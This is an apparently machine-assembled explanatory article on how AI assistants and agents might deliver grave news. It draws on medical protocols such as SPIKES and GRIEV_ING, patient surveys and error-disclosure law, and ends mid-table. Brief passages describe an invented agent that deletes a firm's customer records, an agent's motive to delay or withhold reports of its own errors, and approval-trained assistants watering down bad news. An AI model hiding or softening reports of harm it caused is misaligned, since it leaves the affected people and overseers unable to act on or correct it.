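# How AI systems should deliver grave, distressing or irreversible news

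## What counts as grave news and how an AI comes to deliver it

Grave news is information that sharply worsens a person's view of their future or reports a serious loss. Doctors, police officers and managers have long delivered it, and medicine in particular has developed training and research on how to do it well. Software now does some of this work. Chatbots explain test results to patients, phones summarise family emails, and AI programs that operate other software sometimes have to report damage they caused. People disagree about how such messages should sound, what should come first and how much unrequested information they should include.

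### From bad news to grave news

Most writing on the subject starts from a definition by the oncologist Robert Buckman, which *Preferences of the Saudi Population in Breaking Bad Medical News* dates to 1984. Buckman restated it in *Breaking bad news* (2005), describing bad news as news that "adversely and seriously affects an individual's view of his or her future". A survey of 192 Sudanese doctors, also titled *Breaking bad news* (Dafallah, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020), quotes a stronger wording from Buckman's 1992 book, in which the news "drastically and negatively alters" that view.

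On either wording, how bad the news is depends on the gap between what a person expected and what is true, so the medical facts alone don't determine it. In *Breaking Bad News*, a training video for the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center, Buckman concluded that a doctor cannot tell how bad the news is without some idea of what the patient already expects. A diagnosis of early, treatable cancer is bad news for someone who came in for a routine check but a relief to someone who expected to die. This is a problem for software, which often receives a document and very little information about the person reading it.

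Other medical definitions are looser. Dafallah and colleagues also count messages that leave a person with fewer choices or with no hope. Post, Badea and colleagues (2022) observe in *Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine* that the label can cover anything from a delayed appointment to a terminal diagnosis, and they restrict their own argument to cases where death is nearly certain. The threshold for "grave" lies somewhere between those two, so a delayed appointment falls below it unless the patient loses a treatment because of the delay. According to *Self-assessment of residents in breaking bad news; skills and barriers*, patients dislike hearing doctors call their news "bad", and "serious news" is the better term.

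Buckman's definition also applies outside illness. *Being the Best Bearer of Bad Tidings* (Sweeny and Shepperd, 2007) applies the same analysis to lovers breaking up, teachers reporting failing grades, officers reporting war casualties and managers announcing layoffs. The definition also covers a firm that learns its customer records are gone, or a saver who learns their money is gone, because the news changes the future they expected. It fits some other losses less well. Someone whose only photographs of a dead parent have been erased may have the same plans as the day before, but the news is still grave because of what they have lost. A workable definition of grave news therefore has to include serious loss as well as changes to a person's future.

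*8.1 Bad News Situations*, a textbook chapter on workplace communication, uses a definition from Kitz and colleagues (2023) under which information is bad news if at least one party perceives it as negative. The sender doesn't have to notice, so an automatic summary can deliver bad news even if its software doesn't distinguish a death from a routine reminder.

### Models, assistants and agents

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce text in reply to what it is given. It is one type of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls general-purpose AI, which is software that can perform many kinds of task. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a language model set up for conversation and everyday help. Developers usually train assistants further on people's judgements of which replies are better.

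An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running code, sending messages or deleting files. The line between assistant and agent is blurry, and many products are both. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, counts a system as an agent only if it can do most of a task independently while still relying on its user for critical decisions. In practice, the system must be able to choose its own tools and have write access to a computer. Write access matters here because a system that can change or delete files may have to report a loss that it caused.

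### Four ways an AI comes to deliver the news

The simplest way for an AI to deliver grave news is to relay a message that someone else wrote, usually in shortened form. The Mac Observer's *Apple Intelligence Misreports Death as 'Critically ill'* recounts a case from Reddit. A user had switched on Apple's automatic email summaries, and the feature summarized an email about a relative's funeral arrangements as saying that the relative was critically ill. The user was distressed and turned the feature off for good. Two wrong words can mislead badly, since "critically ill" implies that there may still be time to visit. A single post cannot show how often such errors happen.

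An AI may also interpret a document that the person already has but does not understand. Sim (2026), in *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI*, an article from the Mount Sinai hospital system, reports that patients now ask chatbots to help them understand test results, among other things. Changes in medical record-keeping encourage this. McCollom and Tsang (2026), in *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES*, note that electronic records can release results to patients automatically, so some people learn difficult news before they meet their oncologist. They also warn that a language model may give fabricated claims to patients and relatives who enter their information.

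*Communicating Bad News* (Choe, Duarte and colleagues, 2019) cites a study by Choudhry and colleagues of how patients wanted to receive skin biopsy results, which might show a malignancy. About 67% preferred a telephone call, 19.5% a face-to-face meeting and only 5.1% an online portal. The two main reasons were speed and the chance to ask questions. A chatbot is attractive because it offers both at any hour, while a portal offers only speed. However, the study did not ask about chatbots, so it does not show whether patients would trust one to deliver a malignant result.

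Sometimes the grave news is the true answer to a question, with no document involved. *Large Language Models for Cancer Communication*, a 2025 evaluation of how models answer patients and families, includes an example. A woman with breast cancer had surgery that left clear margins, and all 18 of the lymph nodes examined were free of tumour. She then had chemotherapy and died, and her family wants to know why. They already know she died, but they may not be ready for an answer in which the treatment killed her.

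Finally, an AI may have to report harm it caused (an own-error report). This arises mostly with agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that because agents act autonomously, people have less opportunity to step in before a failure does damage. The agent's message may therefore be the first anyone hears of the problem.

These situations differ in ways that affect what a good message would look like.

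| How the news arrives | Who knows first | Did the recipient ask? | Can anything still be saved? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relayed message | The person who wrote it | For a summary, not for this | Seldom the loss itself; perhaps a last visit or a place at the funeral |
| Interpreted document | Usually the specialist who wrote it | Yes, though perhaps expecting something milder | Often, through treatment or planning |
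| Grave answer to a question | Varies; possibly no one the person can reach | Yes | Varies widely |
| Own-error report | Possibly no human at all; the only trace may be the agent's log | No, they asked for a piece of work | Often, but perhaps not for long |

The first column of differences matters in practice because someone who receives a relayed message or a biopsy report could call a human who knows the facts. When an AI agent reports its own error, there may be no such person, so anything the agent omits can stay hidden until someone looks for the missing data.

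It is not always clear whether a person has asked for grave news. A request to summarize an inbox is in one sense a request for everything in it, but someone who asks what a pathology report means has not necessarily asked how long they have to live.

Sweeny and Shepperd offer a way to organize the last column. They sort bad news by how severe its consequences may be, how likely those consequences are if the recipient does nothing, and how much the recipient can control them. When at least two of the three are high, they generally recommend active change, which means gathering information and trying to prevent or repair the harm. When at least two are low, they generally recommend watchful waiting. The exception is a severe and likely outcome that nobody can do much about, for which they recommend acceptance, meaning the work of rearranging one's life around the loss. They based the scheme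 on earlier research on coping and risk, and they offer it as guidance, without claiming that it predicts the best response in each case.

Two features of the scheme apply well to software. First, it concerns the consequences of an event rather than the event itself, so a loss can be irreversible while much of what follows from it can still be changed. Second, control over those consequences can be lost over time. In Sweeny and Shepperd's example, a student who learns several weeks before the end of term that they are failing a course can still study or ask for extra work, but a student who learns this after final grades are in can do much less. The chance of recovering deleted files can shrink in the same way if the system keeps writing new data over the space they occupied.

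### Tone, order and candour

Whoever writes such a message, whether a person or a program, has to decide on its tone and order, among other things. Tone is the emotional register, such as warm, formal, brisk or apologetic. Order determines what the reader sees first. A letter of dismissal can open with the dismissal or with three paragraphs about the company's difficult year.

Candour means saying nothing false and also volunteering what the recipient would want to know, which is much harder. Dafallah and colleagues cite work by Elsiddek and colleagues in which only 25% of Sudanese patients with gastrointestinal cancers heard their correct diagnosis. Doctors told the rest that they had a mass or a lump, which was true but left out that it was cancer. Some doctors also misstate the facts. In a 2001 study by Lamont and Christakis that Sweeny and Shepperd cite, 40% of physicians admitted giving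 patients inaccurate estimates of how long they would live, mostly on the optimistic side.

The three choices interfere with one another. Sweeny and Shepperd warn that a messenger who tries to satisfy the recipient or reduce their distress may end up watering down the news, because worse news reliably leaves people less satisfied and more upset. An assistant rewarded in training for replies that people like could plausibly come to do the same. Post, Badea and colleagues separate the decision to disclose from the act of disclosing. This distinction helps keep the choices apart, because candour starts with the decision, while tone and order are part of the act.

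There are four competing views on how an AI should make these choices. Clinicians who teach SPIKES, a six-step protocol for delivering bad news, say the messenger should first find out what the person knows and wants to know, and should give some warning before the news. Advocates of open error disclosure say whoever caused or discovered a harm should promptly tell the affected people everything relevant about it. A third group thinks a machine should state plainly what happened and what part it played, without displaying remorse. A fourth thinks a human should deliver grave news, so an AI that discovers it should hand it off.

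### Three cases

The following cases are invented. Each leaves something out that a real assistant or agent might not know either.

**Case A.** A user asks an assistant to summarise their unread messages. Most are routine, but in one, a relative writes that the user's brother has died. The user has not mentioned the brother, and nothing in the inbox shows whether anyone has reached the user by phone.

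**Case B.** A user pastes a biopsy report into a chat and asks what it means. The report shows advanced cancer that has spread from the organ where it began. The user does not say whose report it is, whether a doctor has discussed it with them, or how much they want to know.

**Case C.** A firm asked an agent to clean up its database. While doing this, the agent deleted the firm's customer records, and the newest backup is three months old. The employee who assigned the job expects a short note saying it is finished. No one at the firm knows yet that the records are gone, and it is unclear whether any of the last three months' data can be recovered from elsewhere.

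## The view from medicine: prepare and ask before telling

For much of the twentieth century, doctors withheld news like that in case B from patients. *SPIKES* (Baile, Buckman and colleagues, 2000), the paper that introduced the six-step protocol, reports that in surveys from 1950 to 1970 most physicians thought it inhumane and damaging to tell people they had cancer. By the late 1970s most doctors disclosed the diagnosis. Relapse, failed treatment and approaching death remained much harder to talk about, and McCollom and Tsang describe clinicians around 2000 who still felt pressure to withhold information in case it diminished hope.

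In a 1982 survey of 1,251 Americans that Baile and colleagues cite, 96% wanted to be told if they had cancer, and 85% wanted a realistic estimate of how long they had to live if the outlook was grave. Baile and colleagues also describe the belief that bad news always causes psychological harm as unsubstantiated. Experiments by the psychologist Abraham Tesser and others showed that people are reluctant to deliver bad news because they feel anxious, feel responsible for the news and fear a bad reaction. When Baile and colleagues polled the audience at a 1998 cancer conference, more than half said the hardest part was being honest without taking away hope. Doctors also had little training. About 42% of those polled had neither taken a course in breaking bad news nor sat in while another clinician did it.

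Baile and colleagues thought that requiring doctors to tell patients everything was not enough on its own. It would have dealt with the secrecy, but they thought a patient who hears the truth without care or support can end up as upset as one who was lied to.

Their case for pacing the news builds on Buckman's point that a messenger who has not asked what the person expects has no good basis for choosing the words or the amount of detail. People in shock also take in very little. In a German survey reported in *Quality of breaking bad news to patients diagnosed with neoplasia* (von Blanckenburg, Köhler and colleagues, 2023), one woman wrote that she missed many details in the first conversation and thought of her questions only afterwards. On this view, pacing is part of disclosure, because a patient who is told everything at once may not take it in.

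### The six steps, and what a text chat keeps of them

Baile and colleagues compare the conversation to resuscitation, in which each task depends on the one before it. They add that some conversations will not need all six steps.

**Setting** begins before the patient comes in. The clinician rehearses what to say and how to respond to tears or difficult questions, then finds a private room or at least draws the curtains around the bed. The clinician silences phones and pagers and lets the patient choose which relatives should be there. Sitting down relaxes the patient and shows that the clinician is not in a rush.

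Very little of this carries over to a text chat. A model cannot choose the room, and the user may be reading on a bus or at work. ONS Voice, a publication for cancer nurses, advises nurses giving results remotely to ask when the patient can talk without distractions. A model can ask this too, and can suggest having someone nearby. McCollom and Tsang, adapting the protocol to video appointments, recommend turning off notifications and sending the link in advance to relatives who live far away. They also note that patients may be more comfortable at home. Chat users have the added advantage of choosing when to start and stop.

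In the **Perception** step, the clinician finds out what the patient already understands. Baile and colleagues suggest open questions, such as what the patient has been told so far or why they think they had the scan. The answers reveal misunderstandings, wishful thinking and the patient's vocabulary. McCollom and Tsang also suggest asking what the patient has read online. This step works best in text because it consists of a question and an answer. A model may also need it more than a doctor, who has the patient's chart.

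**Invitation** means finding out how much the patient wants to hear. In one sample question, the clinician offers a choice between going through all the information and sketching out the results to spend more time on the treatment plan. If the patient does not want details, the clinician offers to answer questions later or to talk to a relative or friend. Baile and colleagues regard avoiding information as a valid way of coping, which may become more common as an illness gets worse. In The ASCO Post's *Don't Always Expect Questions From Patients About Prognosis*, Baile points out that some patients are reluctant to ask, so the doctor should ask them how much they want to know.

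A model can easily ask permission before giving results, but the request itself may reveal that the news is bad. If an assistant explains harmless results immediately and asks permission only before bad ones, users will soon learn what the request means. *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for oncologists* reports that some patients had reservations about this step even in person, and that some feared a strict protocol would distance them from the doctor.

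One partial solution, from Baile and colleagues, is to discuss the patient's preferences when ordering the test, before anyone knows the result. McCollom and Tsang similarly advise teaching patients to set their preferences in the online portal. An assistant could ask users in advance how they want to receive medical results, or ask the same short question before explaining any biopsy report. Either way, the question would reveal less about the result.

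The clinician delivers the news in the **Knowledge** step. They first give a warning shot, such as "Unfortunately I've got some bad news to tell you", then state the facts in small pieces, checking along the way that the patient understands. They use plain words, saying that a cancer has "spread" rather than "metastasized". Baile and colleagues warn against excessive bluntness, which can leave patients isolated and angry. They also warn against saying that nothing more can be done, because pain control and symptom relief may still matter a great deal to the patient.

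Plain wording transfers well to text, but pacing takes more effort. A chatbot can fill a page about a pathology report in seconds, showing the diagnosis, the staging system and the survival statistics all at once. To give the news in pieces, it has to stop after the first one and wait. A warning shot is also less effective on a screen, because the reader can see the next sentence before taking in the warning. A later section covers experiments on warnings and order that help show how much this matters.

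In the **Emotion** step, the clinician watches for a reaction, identifies the feeling and its cause, and then says something that connects the two. In the paper's example, a patient cries on hearing that chemotherapy is not working. The doctor moves closer, offers a tissue, pauses, and says he knows this is not what she wanted to hear. Baile and colleagues warn that discussing anything else is difficult until the emotion has eased. About 52% of the doctors at the 1998 conference expected this to be the hardest step. In CancerNetwork's *SPIKES Six-Point Protocol Helps Physicians Break Bad News*, Buckman said the method is meant to put some space between messenger and message, so that the messenger can be supportive even though the message is bad.

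A model communicating by text lacks most of what the clinician relies on here. It cannot see the user's face, and a ten-minute gap between messages may mean that the user is crying or that someone came to the door. It also cannot sit in silence with a person. The nearest equivalent is a short reply that doesn't ask the user to respond. When the user describes a feeling, the model can respond to it. When they don't, the model should follow Baile and colleagues' advice for silent patients and ask an open question before assuming what the person feels.

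The last step, **Strategy and Summary**, covers what happens next. The clinician first asks whether the patient is ready to discuss treatment, then presents the options, makes the decision with the patient and corrects any misunderstandings. Patients with a clear plan are less likely to feel anxious and uncertain. The clinician also returns to hope at this point, focusing on goals that are still achievable.

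A chatbot cannot order a scan or take responsibility for a treatment plan, but it can help a user prepare questions for the oncologist and decide whom to bring to the appointment. Writing also has an advantage over speech, because the user can reread it once the shock has passed.

### When the news is a death

SPIKES grew out of cancer care, where the patient is alive and has decisions to make. Others have adapted it widely. McCollom and Tsang list a version for dementia, versions for particular cultures, and PEWTER, a model for mental health emergencies that adds an explicit warning step and ends with "regrouping". They also describe REMAP, which extends the approach from a single disclosure to a series of conversations about a patient's goals.

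Telling a family about a sudden death calls for a different approach, because there is no treatment to plan and often no earlier conversation to build on. Cherri Hobgood and colleagues published GRIEV_ING in 2005 to train emergency doctors for this situation. The doctor gathers the family and calls in resources such as a chaplain or social worker. The doctor then identifies themselves and the patient by name, finds out what the family knows of the day's events, and briefly explains what happened. The V stands for "verify", saying clearly that the person has died. The underscore stands for space, time for the family to absorb the news. Afterwards the doctor invites questions, deals with practical matters such as belongings and viewing the body, and gives the family a way to get in touch later.

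The training requires the word "died" or "dead" because euphemisms are easy to misunderstand. A relative who hears that a patient is "gone" may ask where they went, and "we lost him" can sound like an administrative problem. The risk is at least as great in a phone notification, where the reader hears no tone of voice and cannot ask the writer what a vague phrase means.

GRIEV_ING also has no equivalent of the invitation in SPIKES. A family cannot sensibly choose how much to know about whether someone is alive, but they can choose how much to hear about how the person died. An assistant in case A could therefore say that the brother has died and ask before giving any details from the relative's message. It still could not gather anyone around the user, and if it paused to give the user space after the news, they would be left with an empty chat window.

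### What patients want and what they get

Surveys of patients support some parts of the protocol more than others. *Breaking bad news–what patients want and what they get* (Seifart et al., 2014) surveyed 350 German cancer patients about how they had first heard their diagnosis and how they would have liked to hear it. Only 46.2% were completely satisfied. This figure describes ordinary practice, since the survey did not compare doctors who followed SPIKES with those who did not. Patients who rated the conversation more highly also reported a better emotional state afterwards, but the correlation was weak (about 0.26), and distress may have affected their memories.

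The patients' priorities fit this view less well. Reuters Health reported that, of the ten items they rated most important, five concerned how the doctor provides information, three how the conversation ends and two the setting. None came from the Perception, Invitation or Emotion steps, yet asking first and responding to feelings distinguish SPIKES from a clear explanation in a quiet room. The gap between what patients wanted and what they experienced was widest on prognosis, about which they wanted to hear more than their doctors told them.

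Von Blanckenburg and colleagues asked 319 German women with cervical cancer or a serious precancerous condition similar questions. The women rated each item from 1 ("entirely") to 4 ("not at all"), first for what had happened and then for what they would have wanted. Lower numbers mean that something happened more fully or that the women wanted it more.

| What the doctor might do | SPIKES step | Wanted | Experienced |
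| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take enough time | Setting | 1.04 | 1.21 |
| Ask about her concerns | Perception | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| Ask what she knows and what else she wants to know | Perception | 1.43 | 1.88 |
| Say at the start that there is bad news | Invitation | 1.66 | 1.96 |
| State the diagnosis clearly | Knowledge | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Let her show her feelings | Emotion | 1.22 | 1.55 |
| Show compassion | Emotion | 1.50 | 1.52 |
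| Explain alternative treatments | Strategy | 1.50 | 2.52 |

The women wanted a clear diagnosis more than they wanted compassion. An early warning had the weakest support of all 19 items in the paper's main comparison, though its average of 1.66 was closer to "entirely" than to "not at all". The averages are safer to rely on than the percentages that von Blanckenburg and colleagues also report, because some of the percentages are arithmetically incompatible with them. Women with the precancerous condition received a shorter questionnaire, which may explain the mismatch. Memory is also a problem because the women who had fertility-preserving cancer surgery had been diagnosed, on average, more than nine years earlier.

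Both German teams recommend a second conversation. Seifart and colleagues suggest delivering the news in two stages, and Reuters Health reported that many of their patients had felt unable to make decisions at the first visit. This may be the part of the medical view that a chatbot fits best, because it can repeat an explanation at any hour, and again the next day, without an appointment.

The most direct support for the invitation comes from Ethiopia. In *Perspectives of Protocol Based Breaking Bad News among Medical Patients and Physicians*, Fisseha, Mulugeta and colleagues (2020) interviewed 360 patients at a teaching hospital in Addis Ababa, most of whom had illnesses other than cancer. Only 30.6% were entirely satisfied with the interaction, and satisfaction was associated with whether the doctor had asked how much information they wanted (P = 0.025). This was a survey at a single hospital,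 and the doctors who asked may also have communicated better in other ways.

Fisseha and colleagues also found that doctors can prepare patients well and then fail to tell them much. In their study, 72.2% of patients said their doctor had fully met the standard of warning them beforehand, more than the 61.4% who felt strongly that a doctor should. Only 21.4% said their doctor had fully met the standard for simple and clear language, and 11.4% for disclosing the outcome and prognosis. An AI assistant would repeat this failure if it asked thoughtful questions and then gave a vague answer.

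### Better skills, uncertain benefits

Researchers have tested training in breaking bad news many times, usually by watching clinicians talk to actors. Johnson and Panagioti (2018), in *Interventions to Improve the Breaking of Bad or Difficult News by Physicians*, combined 17 controlled studies of doctors and medical students. They measured effects in standard deviations so that studies using different scales could be compared. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

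Training improved observers' ratings of news delivery by 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 1.01) and clinicians' own confidence by 0.60. Courses based on SPIKES improved the ratings by 1.14, compared with 0.52 for courses using another framework or none. Johnson and Panagioti advise caution about that comparison because they had limited information on how closely each course followed its stated model. The results also varied greatly between studies, and most studies measured skills soon after the course. SPIKES courses may also have produced higher ratings because the scoring sheets rewarded the behaviours those courses had just taught, whether or not those behaviours help anyone.

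A more recent randomised study, *Training to Promote Empathic Communication in Graduate Medical Education*, fits the same pattern. In this study of 149 trainee doctors in internal medicine and surgery, a workshop with bedside feedback increased observable communication behaviours by 33%, again with actors playing the patients.

Only one of the 17 studies in the meta-analysis measured depression or anxiety in real patients. *Effect of Communication Skills Training Program for Oncologists Based on Patient Preferences* (Fujimori and colleagues, 2014) randomly assigned 30 Japanese oncologists to a two-day workshop or a control group, and surveyed 1,192 of their patients. The workshop taught SHARE, a model built on Japanese patients' preferences. It covers how to create a supportive environment, deliver the news, provide additional information, and offer reassurance and emotional support.

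The ASCO Post's *Oncologist Communication Skills Training Program Effective for Both Oncologists and Patients* reports that patients of the trained oncologists were less depressed afterwards (P = 0.027) and trusted their doctors more (P = 0.009). Their anxiety and their satisfaction with how the doctor communicated did not differ significantly. Johnson and Panagioti put the combined effect on depression and anxiety at 0.17 standard deviations, which is small, and the confidence interval nearly reached zero.

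Stovall (2015), in *Oncology Communication Skills Training*, gives further reasons for caution about the trial. Only 30 of the 153 oncologists at the two hospitals agreed to take part, so the volunteers may have been unusually interested in communication. The researchers also recruited all eligible patients, including those who were not about to receive bad news. The trial therefore gives some evidence that trained doctors are better for patients in general, but it can't separate out the cases in which those doctors delivered a grave diagnosis.

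A larger American trial was less encouraging. Curtis and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2013) randomly assigned 391 internal medicine trainees and 81 nurse practitioner trainees to usual education or to eight sessions with simulated patients. According to GeriPal, a website on geriatrics and palliative care, each session lasted four hours, and the researchers then surveyed patients with serious illnesses such as advanced cancer and heart failure. Patients rated communication at 6.5 out of 10 after the training and 6.3 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Patients of the trained group also had higher depression scores, averaging 10.0 compared with 8.8 on a scale from 0 to 24.

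The higher depression scores may be due to chance, since depression was a secondary outcome. Trained clinicians may also have raised painful subjects more often, which could sadden patients and still be what they wanted. The trial cannot separate these explanations, but it gives reason not to assume that a conversation that looks kinder to an observer leaves the patient better off. Selman, a researcher at the University of Bristol, describes a review of 153 training programmes in end-of-life care that reached a similar conclusion. In randomised trials, training improved empathy with actors, but the evidence on real patients was inconclusive.

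Tests of AI systems would have the same gap. A developer could grade a chatbot's replies to invented patients against the six steps, and a good model would probably score highly. But like the studies with actors, this wouldn't show whether the approach helps people. To find that out, researchers would have to follow real people after they received grave news and measure what they understood, how they felt and whether they got care in time.

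### The wish not to know

The invitation is for people who do not want all the information, usually a minority. In a study of 250 patients at a Scottish cancer centre that Baile and colleagues cite, 91% wanted to know their chances of cure. The same person can also want details on one topic but not another. In an earlier survey of about 500 cancer patients by Fujimori and colleagues, 90% wanted detailed information about their illness, while 30% preferred not to hear their life expectancy. An assistant that asks only once whether someone wants to know "everything" would miss this difference, so it should ask again before moving from the diagnosis to survival.

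*Self-assessment of residents in breaking bad news; skills and barriers* reports that younger people, women and people with more education tend to want more detail, and that culture and ethnicity also make a difference. These averages are a poor guide to what one user wants to hear. A model that guessed from someone's name or way of writing would sometimes withhold a diagnosis from a person who wanted it, when it could have asked in one sentence how much they wanted to know.

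Doctors may also overestimate how much cultures differ in what patients want. In a study by Fisseha and colleagues, about 97% of Ethiopian patients agreed that doctors should disclose their prognosis, with 53.5% choosing the strongest answer and 43.7% agreeing "very much". The paper compares only the 53.5% with figures above 89% elsewhere. Of the 111 doctors in the study, 95.5% thought patients wanted to know their diagnosis and prognosis, but 52% believed that telling them everything would take away hope and reduce survival.

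Family involvement is a clearer difference. Only about a third of the Ethiopian doctors thought the patient should be the first to hear, and Fisseha and colleagues cite a similar share from Saudi Arabia. SPIKES can accommodate telling a relative first if the patient chooses it. McCollom and Tsang note that some people want a trusted person to pass the information on, and suggest that anxious patients name someone to look at their portal results for them. A chatbot cannot easily tell whether the patient has made such an arrangement. The user may be the relative the patient chose, or a relative trying to keep the diagnosis from the patient.

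A wish not to know also has limits when action is urgent. Someone can decline to hear survival figures and lose nothing medically, but they still need to know that a result requires a prompt appointment. Advocates of open disclosure, whose view comes next, address whether waiting for an invitation can itself amount to withholding.

### Case B, turn by turn

A user might paste in a biopsy report showing advanced cancer that has spread and ask what it means. On the medical view, the assistant's first reply should be short. It could offer to explain the report and ask whether it is the user's own and whether a doctor has talked to them about it. It should then offer a choice: "I can go through all of it, or give you the main finding first and stop there." It should not give false reassurance. The assistant should open the same way when the report is harmless, so that its questions don't reveal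 the result.

A chat user may close the window after the AI's opening question, whereas a patient in a consulting room will almost certainly stay for the result. The first reply should therefore also say that the user needs to discuss any biopsy result with the doctor who ordered it, even if they decide not to read further.

Suppose the user answers that the report is theirs, that they expected a cyst, that their appointment is in six days and that they want the main finding. They have given their perception and invitation, so more questions would only delay the answer. The assistant's second reply gives a warning and then the fact: "I'm afraid this is serious. The report shows cancer, and it has spread from where it started." It might add that their doctor may have scans or other results that the report does not include. It ends there, without explaining the staging system or giving survival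 statistics. If the user had written "just tell me" at the start, the assistant would have given this reply immediately.

If the user writes that they can't believe it, the third reply should respond to their disbelief before adding any facts. It could acknowledge that they were expecting something very different and ask whether anyone is with them or could come over. If they write nothing, the assistant can't know why, and it should not fill the silence with more explanation.

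The user may ask at once whether they are going to die. Reassurance would be dishonest, and giving a median survival figure may tell them something they did not mean to ask. The assistant could say that cancer which has spread often cannot be cured, that treatment can often control it for a time, and that the outlook depends heavily on the type of cancer and the person's health. It would then ask whether they want to discuss likely survival now or wait until the appointment. If they want to discuss it now, the assistant should tell them what it can and state the uncertainty plainly.

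Once the user seems ready, and has said so when asked, the assistant can turn to the next few days. It might suggest calling the clinic to ask for an earlier appointment, and help write down three or four questions, including one about alternative treatments. It should also ask the user to put the main finding in their own words, which is the simplest way to discover a misunderstanding in a text conversation. It can end with a brief summary for the user to reread or show to a relative.

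If the user answers the first question by saying they would rather not know, the assistant should leave out the details and tell them to contact the doctor now instead of waiting for the appointment. That advice will probably worry them, but silence could delay their treatment. If the user answers that the report is their mother's, the assistant should ask whether she has seen it and what she wants to know. It can still explain the report to the user, who already has it, and then help them find out how much their mother wants to hear before they tell her anything.

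## The view from error disclosure: tell everything promptly

Baile and colleagues wrote SPIKES for messengers who had done nothing wrong, such as an oncologist reporting that a cancer has spread. A surgeon who left a swab inside a patient caused the harm being reported, as did an AI agent that deleted a firm's records. Advocates of open error disclosure hold that whoever caused a harm must tell the people affected at once and in full, whether or not anyone has asked.

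Much of the case for prompt disclosure rests on the messenger's conflict of interest. The person who made the mistake often knows about it first, may be the only one who knows, and has an obvious motive to keep quiet. If they may also decide when the person affected is ready to hear about it, they can delay to protect themselves and call it tact, sometimes even believing it. A fixed duty to tell takes that decision away from them.

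Those harmed also need the facts to act. A patient may need corrective surgery, and a firm may need to stop using a damaged database. Until they know, they may blame themselves or pay someone to look for the wrong fault. The organisation needs to hear about the error to prevent a repeat.

Silence after an error also does damage by itself. Vincent, Young and Phillips (1994), in *Why do people sue doctors?*, surveyed 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action. The original injury contributed to their decision to sue, but so did insensitive handling and poor communication afterwards. Fewer than 15% of those who had received an explanation found it satisfactory. Because the survey only covered people who were suing, it cannot show how many injured patients received a good explanation and were satisfied.

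### How candour became a legal duty

Doctors who support disclosure have often been guarded when telling patients about errors. *Patients' and Physicians' Attitudes Regarding the Disclosure of Medical Errors* (Gallagher, Waterman and colleagues, 2003) reports on 13 focus groups with 52 patients and 46 doctors. The patients wanted to hear about every harmful error, including why it happened, how the doctors would limit the consequences and how they would prevent another. The doctors agreed that patients should hear about harmful errors, but said they chose their words carefully, often describing the event without saying it was an error.

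A scandal over appalling care at Stafford Hospital led England to make the principle law. Robert Francis, the barrister who led the public inquiry, defined candour in his 2013 report as telling harmed patients what had happened and offering a suitable remedy, even if they had not complained or asked. Parliament approved a version of this duty as Regulation 20 of the Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014. It has applied to NHS bodies since November 2014 and to other registered providers since April 2015.

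Regulation 20 imposes a general duty to be open with patients about their care. Its detailed steps apply after a "notifiable safety incident". For an NHS body, that is an unintended or unexpected incident which, in a health professional's reasonable opinion, has caused or could cause death, severe or moderate harm, or prolonged psychological harm. The provider must then do the following:

1. Tell the patient as soon as reasonably practicable after learning of the incident. If the patient has died or lacks capacity, the provider tells someone acting for them.
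2. Do so in person, with a true account of all the facts it knows on that date.
3. Explain what further enquiries it thinks appropriate.
4. Apologise. (Whether a machine can or should do this is the subject of the next section.)
5. Give the patient reasonable support, both during the conversation and afterwards.
6. Follow up in writing with the same account, the apology and the results of any enquiries.
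7. Keep a record of all this, including attempts to reach a patient who did not respond or did not want to talk.

The second step addresses the usual excuse for delay, that the investigation is still going on, by requiring the provider to say what it knows now, identify what it is still looking into, and follow up later. Even this strict regulation does not require a hospital to report every slip, because slight harm does not trigger the detailed steps.

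A provider that fails to give the notification commits a criminal offence. The Care Quality Commission, the regulator, brought its first such prosecution in 2020 against University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust. A 91-year-old woman had died after an endoscopy, and the trust neither told her family what had happened nor apologised within a reasonable time. It pleaded guilty and had to pay £12,565, most of it court costs. That is a trivial sum for a hospital trust, so any deterrent probably comes from the publicity.

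### What disclosure did to claims in Michigan

From 2001, the University of Michigan Health System introduced a programme in which it investigated injuries, told patients what it found, and offered compensation when its care had been unreasonable. When it judged the care reasonable, it explained why and defended the case. The programme tested hospital lawyers' long-held fear that admitting errors would bring many more lawsuits.

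In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues used data from 1995 to 2007 to compare the system's record before and after full implementation.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
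| Median time from claim to resolution | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Claims fell by about a third and lawsuits by about two thirds. Total monthly liability costs fell to 41% of their earlier level, as both compensation and legal expenses fell.

A before-and-after design can't show that the programme caused these changes. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during the later part of the study, so some of the drop might have happened anyway. The programme also combined disclosure with money and better investigations, and the study can't separate their effects. The health system was unusual in employing its own doctors and insuring itself, which let it make an offer without first negotiating with several insurers.

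There were good reasons to expect the opposite result. Most patients injured by negligent care never sue, and many never learn that anyone made a mistake. *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2007) modelled what would happen if hospitals told them, and concluded that litigation would probably increase. Even if only a small share of the newly informed patients sued, they could outnumber the patients whom disclosure dissuaded from suing.

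A later study by Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with hospitals that had not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability trends did not worsen at any of them. The feared surge in claims did not happen, but the savings in Michigan may not be typical. This is enough for the ethical argument, because advocates of disclosure only need to show that it is affordable, and would want hospitals to tell patients the truth even if it cost a little more.

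### What organisations learn from crises

Research on corporate crises has a more self-interested focus, which is what a company should say to protect its reputation. The best-known answer is situational crisis communication theory, which W. Timothy Coombs set out in *Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis* (2007). Coombs argues that the response should match how much responsibility people will assign to the organisation. The last column below applies his theory to agents.

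| Type of crisis | Example from business | Recommended response | Parallel for an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
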